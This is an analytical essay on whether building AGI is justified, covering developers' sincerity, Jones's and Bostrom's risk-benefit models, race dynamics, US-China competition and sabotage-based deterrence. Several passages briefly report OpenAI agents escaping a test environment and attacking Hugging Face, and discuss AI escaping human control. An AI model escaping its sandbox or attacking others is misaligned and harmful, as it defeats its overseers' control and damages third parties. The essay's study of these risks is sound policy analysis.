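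Gradual release is also a way of learning from mistakes, which makes sense only when people can recover from them. Altman worries about models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, and wants society to develop defences that would work against any pathogen. Those defences would have to be ready before such a model came out. He acknowledges that adaptation "requires time", so his argument supports a slower pace whenever society falls behind. The argument for gradual release is mainly a reason to introduce AGI in stages once someone has decided to build it, and doesn't show that anyone should build it.

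### Money and prestige

Companies rarely say that they are building AGI to make money, although profit is a normal motive for a company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Marks likewise told the public that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear is also one of Amodei's official reasons.

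Amodei discusses money mostly as an obstacle to regulation. He writes that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year" and that this makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain AI, a problem he calls "the trap". Quartz reads his January essay as partly a "positioning statement". Warning that a product is dangerous can help a business, because it implies to customers that the product is powerful.

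Investment also puts pressure on developers to keep building. Altman says OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power despite its relatively small revenue because it believes in universal prosperity. Whatever the original motive, a company that has committed to such spending needs products to pay for it, and pausing becomes more expensive.

Prestige is harder to document, but Amodei's account of hiring gives some idea of its value. If talented people join Anthropic because of its reputation for responsibility, that reputation is also a commercial asset. A company could adopt a safety practice out of conscience or to attract engineers, and an outsider might not be able to tell which.

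### Are the stated reasons sincere?

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes a pattern that looks hypocritical, but a developer who sincerely believed the reasons for building would act the same way, because they all favor continuing despite the danger. Decisions where a company's stated reason favors one choice and profit favors another are better evidence of whether it is sincere.

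A company's warnings can be weaker evidence that it is sincere about safety than its willingness to accept an expensive pause. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to care only about profit. If a sincere company would publish a warning 90 percent of the time and a purely commercial one 80 percent of the time, a warning should raise the observer's estimate that the company is sincere from 50 to only 53 percent. If a sincere company would accept an expensive pause 50 percent of the time and a commercial one 10 percent of the time, a pause should raise the estimate from 50 to 83 percent.

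Both companies have taken some costly decisions, though each also has a possible commercial explanation.

| Decision | Cost | Possible commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and September 2026 | Lost time against rivals | Its agents had just caused embarrassing incidents |
| OpenAI published its internal measurements of how well its models predict text | Competitors learned where it stood | Shared limits would also restrain those competitors |
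| Anthropic held out against the Pentagon over how it could use Claude | Lost military business and a label as a supply chain risk | A better reputation among customers and recruits |
| Anthropic committed itself to letting in outside evaluators | Less secrecy and control | It wants governments to require the same of rivals |

The pauses are fairly good evidence of sincerity, but weaker than they first appear. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the August pause followed a model's escape from its test environment, and even a purely commercial company might pause after that. If such a company would pause 30 percent of the time, the observer's estimate should rise only to 63 percent. OpenAI also released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but outsiders can't easily check how large that cost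 was.

Pachocki acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that publishing OpenAI's measurements helps its competitors, but says shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is probably the clearest case, because the company lost a customer by refusing. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

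Other decisions fit the commercial explanation better. In February 2026 OpenAI dismantled the mission alignment team it had created to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally the same month, and Altman's principles in April left out OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project. When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

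Amodei's change of mind is harder to interpret. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September he argued for slowing it. He explained that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. If he had only wanted an excuse to keep building, he would have had little need to stop saying that a slowdown was untenable. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race by then, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve its lead.

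Both companies have accepted delays of weeks and the loss of some business, but they have weakened or dropped the promises that might have made them stop for long or let a rival win. This is consistent with leaders who are sincerely worried about AI and will accept some losses to reduce the danger, but will not leave the race.

Even if the leaders of AI companies were completely sincere, that would be little evidence of whether they are right. People who decided years ago that nobody should build powerful AI are unlikely to be running AI companies now, so the leaders would mostly be sincere believers in building it even if the arguments for it were bad.

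Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but he gave no test for deciding this. He could name one in advance, such as whether agents that passed all of Anthropic's safety checks later carry out a serious attack. Outsiders would then know when to expect Anthropic to stop, and could see whether it did.

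## Do the expected benefits justify the risk of catastrophe?

Even if developers are sincere, whether AGI is worth building depends largely on how its benefits compare with the chance of a catastrophe. An economist and a philosopher have each tried to work out how large a chance would be acceptable. Their answers range from about 2 percent to 97 percent. Most of the difference comes from what they assume people value, since neither claims to know how dangerous AI is.

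### How large are the claimed benefits?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He concludes that biology is short of talent and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

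He expects this to prevent or cure nearly all natural infectious diseases and most mental illness, cut cancer by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His "dream scenario" for developing countries, which AI for Less Suffering quotes from the same essay, is economic growth of 20 percent a year, enough to make an economy six times as large in a decade. Other people expect superintelligence to protect humanity from nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, attributes this argument to five speakers.

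Amodei raises several of the objections himself, including that cells and animals grow at their own speed and that biological data are often poor. He is very sceptical that even powerful AI could achieve a century of progress in one year. In June 2026 he added that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it. On that timetable, a drug that AI discovered in the third year of his 5-to-10-year period would reach patients in the tenth or eleventh. Regulators can move faster when a treatment clearly works, as they did when they approved COVID vaccines in nine months. But drugs against ageing are especially hard to test, because ageing takes decades and nobody has a reliable way to measure it sooner.

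His forecasts also go somewhat beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year. A century at that pace would cut them by 87 percent, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, but mostly because fewer people died young, so the increase is weak evidence that anyone can slow ageing.

Even a small part of what Amodei predicts would be very valuable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Preventing one in a hundred of these deaths would save about 620,000 lives a year.

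### How likely is a catastrophe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a New York Times reporter that AI had a 99.5 percent chance of killing him, according to an article that Currier (2025) reposted. Most estimates are far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

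These numbers are weak evidence. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction that we can check, as we can check a weather forecaster's record. In the AI Impacts survey, forecasts of automation depended heavily on how the questions were worded, and the answers about extinction may too. People who believe AI is very dangerous are also more likely to spend their careers warning about it, while those who think it is safe are more likely to build it, so neither group is a fair sample.

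The estimates also differ in whether they cover only extinction or include a permanent loss of control, and in whether they assume that companies will carry on as they are or that governments will step in. Nielsen (2025) argues that many people dismiss the risk because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control. In his view, the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, which would also make dangerous technologies easier to create. Someone who counts only the risk of AI escaping human control could therefore give a much lower number than Nielsen without disagreeing about what AI will be able to do.

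So many informed people take the risk of catastrophe seriously that it would be unreasonable to treat it as negligible. But we can't tell from their estimates whether the risk is 2 percent or 20 percent, and that difference is often enough to change whether the expected benefits justify it.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g, but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep the AI running as long as

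v(c) < g/δ

where c is a person's yearly consumption and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by c. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by how people trade money against small risks of death, and average consumption is about $40,000. That makes v about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so at some point the risk is no longer worth taking.

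Jones sets g at 10 percent, about five times normal American growth. For δ he tries 1 and 2 percent, which he admits are "completely made up". At 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below v's current value of 6, so society should switch the AI off at once. At 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so society should keep the AI running until v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. These are Jones's results for a 1 percent yearly risk:

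| γ | Years of use | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the average American is already at six-sevenths of it. Even infinite wealth could make that person's life only a sixth better, which is a poor reason to risk dying. People in poor countries are much further from the ceiling, so Jones expects them to accept more risk.

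Jones then considers a single gamble, in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits from then on. He also assumes that AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
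|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even infinite wealth does little to raise the acceptable level of risk. Longer lives raise it much more, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 25 percent even if nobody became any richer. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on Amodei's medical forecasts than on his economic ones.

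The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Its cutoffs for acceptable risk are much less reliable, because people's choices about small risks to themselves may reveal little about how they value everyone's survival. The model also leaves out safety research. Jones acknowledges that delay could be best if it lowers the risk, and *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause is best in certain cases.

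### Longer lives against extinction

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies existential risk, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, so forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either.

His basic comparison uses two figures. People now have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises expected life when

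(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is 97.1 percent. The arithmetic is right. At a risk of 96 percent, people could expect 56 years on average instead of 40, although in 24 cases out of 25 they would all die immediately.

Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and the figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. The first and third rows of this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the others follow from the same method.

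| Assumption | Largest risk at which launching pays |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years left after success | 97% |
| 120 years left, roughly Amodei's doubled lifespan | 67% |
| 60 years left | 33% |
| 1,400 years left, with each year counting 3% less than the one before | 44% |
| The same, but the treatments take ten years to arrive | 31% |

Bostrom uses the 3 percent discount in most of his later models. It more than halves the acceptable risk because most of the 1,400 years are far away. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so he later assumes that each extra year adds slightly less value than the one before.

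### When is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's more interesting question is when to launch. Each year of waiting leads to the deaths of about 2.5 percent of the people now alive, but gives researchers time to make the launch safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 25 percentage points, which easily outweighs those deaths. Later years lower it by less, and eventually another year of waiting leads to more deaths than it prevents.

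If people die at a rate m0 before launch and m1 after a successful one, and the risk falls at a continuous rate r, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching when the risk reaches

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. Starting from a 50 percent risk, this gives:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
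| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

These waits match the paper's, except for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year. For that case the paper gives 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31, so the printed figure is probably a copying error. The waits are longest when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research makes little difference, waiting mostly means that more people die before AGI arrives. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk it can, so a long wait adds little.

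In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up greatly once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore recommends moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing before its full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI is available immediately and carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause is 1.3 years.

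This advice depends on the system being safe to study before launch. In Bostrom's models, AI can cause a catastrophe only once someone launches it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a much more capable system could escape the same way, a developer would take on much of the risk as soon as it built the system. The pause also requires a leader that is far enough ahead to stop, and Bostrom estimates that the leading developers are only a few months apart. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful countries, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

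### What if future generations count?

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In a footnote, he explains that the risk in his models can also mean the expected share of the population that dies. So in his basic comparison, a 90 percent chance of killing everyone is as bad as killing a random 90 percent of people for certain. Jones also treats the two as equal, but acknowledges that many people would not. A surviving tenth of humanity could still have descendants, which extinction would rule out.

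Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), finds it striking that Bostrom leaves out future generations, because his earlier work helped make them a central concern. In 2003, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. He says his new paper covers only one perspective, but its title and advice could easily lead readers to take it as a complete answer.

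The best time to launch depends heavily on whether the goal is humanity's survival or the interests of people alive today. Suppose only humanity's survival matters, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of ending humanity each year until a successful launch removes them. If AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, humanity should wait about 22 years, until the risk is below 1 percent. Under Bostrom's formula, people alive today should launch at once.

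The answer also depends on the other dangers humanity faces. If they had a 1 percent chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait would be only 1.4 years. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concluded that, in general, delay tends to reduce total existential risk when AI risk is high compared with all the others, and to increase it when AI risk is low. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised to find that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that it would be rational for selfish people to accept more. A developer who wants to live to see the benefits may therefore launch earlier than is best for future generations.

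Giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite wealth, Jones finds that it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI only makes people richer, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI also halves the death rate. The risk rises in the second case because longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time, and that gain lasts forever. But this result assumes that nobody would ever find another way to extend lives without this AI.

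### What if the benefits could arrive without AGI?

A benefit counts in favour of AGI only if people wouldn't get it otherwise. If ordinary medical research or specialised AI halved the death rate anyway, AGI would again add only wealth. In Jones's model, with 10 percent growth and γ at 2, the acceptable risk would then fall from 29 percent to about 4 percent.

Bostrom's best pause in the scenario above would also grow, from 1.3 years to 6.3, if the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old as soon as AGI became available but before anyone deployed it. With a discount of 1.5 percent a year, the best pause would be 14.9 years. People who could rely on such a fall in five years would have less reason to hurry even before it happened.

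Bostrom doubts that this will happen soon, since new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. But treatments discovered by a superintelligence would face many of the same delays, and he assumes in his models that the death rate drops as soon as a launch succeeds. Ordinary medicine will probably deliver some of the benefits Amodei describes eventually, which means much of what AGI offers is getting them earlier. That still matters a great deal to someone dying now, but much less to humanity over centuries.

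### What if nobody knows the risk?

If the choice is between launching now and never launching, an uncertain risk can be treated as a known risk equal to its average. People who wait instead may learn more, but this is worth surprisingly little in Bostrom's basic comparison.

Suppose AI is equally likely to carry a 1 percent or a 99 percent risk of killing everyone. Launching at once gives each person 700 years of life on average. If people could first find out which risk was real, they would launch if it was 1 percent and otherwise live out their remaining 40 years, for an average of 713 years. The information adds only 13 years, so it would be worth waiting about nine months for. Yet it would cut the chance that AI causes human extinction from 50 percent to half of 1 percent.

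The information is worth so little because, in this comparison, people who die in an extinction lose only the 40 years they would otherwise have had. Anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than eight billion ordinary deaths should be willing to wait far longer for better evidence. Counting only those lost years may also help explain why safety tests increase the expected value by at most 3.6 percent in Bostrom's own model, although he attributes the small increase mainly to the weak and infrequent tests he assumes. He does find that launching when tests go well and waiting when they go badly is better than fixing a launch date in advance.

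Developers should be more cautious because current estimates of the benefits and risks are so poor, and launching too early could cause a catastrophe that nobody could reverse. If they wait too long, they can still launch later, though some people AGI could have saved will have died in the meantime.

### Who has agreed to the gamble?

Even a favourable bet can be wrong to make with other people's lives. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The comparison is unfair to Bostrom in one respect, because the people in his argument could gain centuries of life. But the taxi driver asks the passengers for consent, while AI developers do not ask the people they put at risk.

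In his reply, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in", among other conditions.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that people haven't consented to dying of old age either, and that a ban would deny a chance of survival to those who want to take it. That would be a serious harm. But Bostrom's comparison with surgery weakens this defense, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the odds are good, and nobody has asked the people AGI would affect for theirs.

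People would also differ in how much risk they had reason to accept. With a 3 percent discount rate and a successful launch worth 1,400 years of life, someone with ten years left gains from a launch if the risk of catastrophe is below 76 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 34 percent. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want AGI sooner, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. That may be fair, but an earlier launch would still expose young people to a risk that many of them have good reason to refuse. A majority vote would be better than letting a few companies decide, though the losing side would face the same danger as the winners.

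### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Bostrom deliberately avoids distinguishing AGI from superintelligence, but the calculation is different for each. A system that matched a median professional at most desk work could make people much richer, and many cheap copies of it would help with medical research, but there is little reason to think it could keep people alive for 1,400 years. It would also be less likely than superintelligence to kill everyone. The closest case to such a system in Jones's model has fast growth and no change in mortality, and the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if γ is 2. Superintelligence is closer to the case with infinite wealth and half the death rate, where the acceptable risk is 30 percent. The larger benefits of superintelligence could therefore justify a larger risk, but superintelligence is probably also more dangerous.

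The decision to build human-level AI is hard to separate from the decision to build superintelligence if the first system helps to build the second. Suppose a human-level system would bring 10 percent growth with a 1 percent risk of extinction. In Jones's model, with γ still at 2, building it raises expected welfare by about 4 percent. Now suppose there is an even chance that companies would go on to build a superintelligence with a 40 percent risk of extinction. Building the human-level system then lowers expected welfare by about 5 percent, even if a successful superintelligence would bring infinite wealth and halve the death rate. If the risk from superintelligence were only 10 percent, building the human-level system would raise expected welfare by 16 percent.

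Someone who considers superintelligence too dangerous can therefore still support building human-level AI, but only if they have good reason to believe that companies would stop there. OpenAI and Anthropic are currently trying to go further, and AI already does part of that work.

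## Does competition justify taking part?

A company can believe that superintelligence is too dangerous and still try to build it. If rivals will build it regardless, staying out removes a careful competitor and leaves the danger in place. Anthropic and OpenAI both give versions of this argument. Its strength depends largely on how a new competitor changes the behaviour of the others.

### A careful company and its rival

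The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose one company is certain to build AGI if nobody competes with it, and has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster when it does. A more careful company is deciding whether to enter. It would have a 30 percent chance of finishing first, and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it won. But its presence would also make the rival hurry, which adds *a* percentage points to the rival's risk. If the careful company enters, the total risk in percent is

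0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (20 + a) = 17 + 0.7a

If the developer stays out, the risk is 20 percent. Entry lowers that risk only if haste adds less than about 4.3 points. If haste adds 2 points, entry cuts the risk to 18.4 percent, and if haste adds 8, entry raises it to 22.6 percent.

In general, the limit on *a* is p(r − c)/(1 − p), where p is the careful company's chance of winning, c is its own disaster risk and r is its rival's. Changing one assumption at a time gives these limits:

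| Change to the example | Entry lowers the risk if *a* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 points |
| The careful company has a 10% chance of winning | 1.1 points |
| The careful company has a 50% chance of winning | 10 points |
| Its own disaster risk is 15% | 2.1 points |
| The rival's disaster risk is 40% | 12.9 points |
| Haste adds *a* to both companies' risks | 3 points |

The example also assumes that the rival would succeed anyway. Suppose instead that the rival might give up or run out of money without a competitor, whereas entry makes AGI certain. If the rival's chance of succeeding alone is below 85 percent, entry raises the total risk even if it doesn't make anyone rush.

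The chance of winning is the easiest of these numbers to estimate, since outsiders can compare companies' models, computing power and money. The safety grades that Axios reported rank developers roughly by carefulness, but they don't show whether one is 1 point safer than another or 10. Nobody can measure *a*, because that would require knowing how the rival would have behaved without the competition.

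A company will also be tempted to present itself as the careful one. Altman makes this argument for OpenAI and Amodei for Anthropic, but the two companies can't each be more careful than the other.

### How a race wears down safety

A model of how rivals respond to one another can at least suggest what makes *a* large or small. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

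A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams can see each other's abilities, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the second. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − 0.3. Winning that way is worth at most s − 0.3 to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These values are equal at s = 0.3/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If e is 1, the leader chooses 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. If e is 0.5, it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40 percent.

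The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2, so that differences in ability can be up to twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
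| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk in this model. With enmity at 0.5 and all abilities known, adding a third team raises the risk from 23 to 32 percent. Knowing abilities also raises the risk, because teams can tell when cutting corners on safety would decide the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind knows that it would, whereas a team that knows nothing about anyone's ability has to weigh a certain loss of safety against a small chance of deciding the race.

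There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak. When ability matters little and the teams barely mind losing, it can be safer for them all to know every team's ability than for each to know only its own. It is never riskier than either for teams to know nobody's ability, including their own.

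These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that safety always slows teams down, that teams can't make agreements, and that nothing can go wrong until the end, as Bostrom's models of when to launch also assume.

Some experimental evidence suggests that competition itself makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. An experimental game is very different from running an AI company, but if companies behave similarly, a careful developer that gets ahead may make its rivals less careful. If it falls behind, it will face the same pressure, and its own risk may rise above 10 percent.

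### The most optimistic developer decides

Competition creates another problem even when nobody is hostile or greedy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each member can take a step that affects all the others. Everyone wants what is best for the group, but their estimates of the effects differ. If each acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because the member who most overestimates its benefits can take it alone.

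Suppose that building AGI would be a mistake, and that each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With 20 developers, it is 88 percent. If the five developers instead went ahead only when a majority thought it worthwhile, the chance of a mistake would be under 1 percent. Real developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are not independent. This makes it less likely that only one of them will be wrong, but more likely that a majority will be.

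Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the idea to AI and warn that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects could never afford to train a frontier model, so far fewer developers can decide for everyone.

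*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Many useful inventions needed only one person to believe in them, and a majority might have blocked them. This is a good reason to let people try things whose failures they can undo, but a poor one for letting a single company risk everyone's survival.

The curse also applies to a developer who enters because others are careless. Such a developer isn't claiming that AGI is safe, but it is claiming to be safer than its rivals, and people can be too optimistic about that as well. Among people who consider founding a careful AI company, those who most overestimate their carefulness are the most likely to go ahead. A founder who estimates a disaster risk of 10 percent should therefore suspect that the true figure is higher. If it is 15 percent, entry does more harm than good once the haste it causes exceeds 2.1 points, compared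 with 4.3 points at 10 percent.

### The case for a national lead

People make the same argument about the United States and China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America needs to slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He adds that very intelligent people in the AI industry have told him this just after admitting they are not experts on China.

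Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more detailed case in 2024. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the United States could use part of its lead to do extra alignment work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He shared Amodei's fear of a permanent dictatorship. Also in 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI.

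Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example in which racing looks rational. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, although this puts all of humanity at risk. But this decision depends on China's chance staying at 20 percent. If a verifiable agreement reduced that chance to 5 percent, holding back would be the better choice. An American race might well increase it.

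A lead also helps only if it is long enough and the leader uses it for safety. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026) cites estimates that Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones. If American companies spent that whole lead on alignment, they would gain much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Restricting China's access to advanced chips could widen the gap, but the US government has loosened some of its export controls.

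Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, since the Trump administration has talked about AI dominance and shown little concern for alignment. September's voluntary accord with AI companies is only weak evidence against this view. Their other main objection is that China might act while the United States was still building a weapon that could disarm it.

### The Manhattan Trap

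Katzke and Futerman turn that last objection into a general argument. They grant two assumptions that advocates of racing rely on: superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational, well informed and determined to survive. They argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should want to avoid a race.

If superintelligence would let one country defeat all others, that country's rivals have good reason to attack its project to build it before the project succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy might prevent an attack, but a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If security were poor, rivals could steal the results and keep up, and the country would not gain the lead it was racing for.

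If AI would give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be worse, because the system would by definition be stronger than any army sent to stop it. Losing control would be more likely too, because a country could pull that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a system that obeyed its owners would give a few people in the winning country overwhelming power over everyone else there. If the United States won, this could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

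Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. In their numerical example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better when q is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. The argument that even imperfect inspection could be enough rests on this low threshold.

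The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, holding back would be the better choice only if a country were more than 50 percent confident that its rival was holding back too. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing see the situation this way, but argue that these advocates overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

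Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who, like them, places a low value on winning alone. A leader who expects to control superintelligence and trusts the people who would run it could accept both their starting assumptions and still want to win.

They are also too optimistic about telling a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI. They expect this to be fairly easy, partly because such a project would need the largest data centres. But OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards more capable systems by building and selling commercial models, so an inspector could find a huge data centre without learning whether its next model was a better office assistant, a step towards superintelligence, or both.

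### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to deter any country from making an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Rivals could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

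The proposal has an advantage over an ordinary treaty because each side can act without trusting the other. But each side has to know when to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but an important improvement in training methods might leave no trace outside the building. A rival's public models would also be a poor guide, since companies keep their strongest ones internal. A country could therefore start a war over a system that posed no threat, or wait for proof until it was too late to act.

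Even perfect information about a rival's models might not be enough without an agreed line that those models must not cross. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies a related assumption, that rivals can detect some level of progress at which stopping a project would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Otherwise a country could attack a data centre and delay the work by only a few months.

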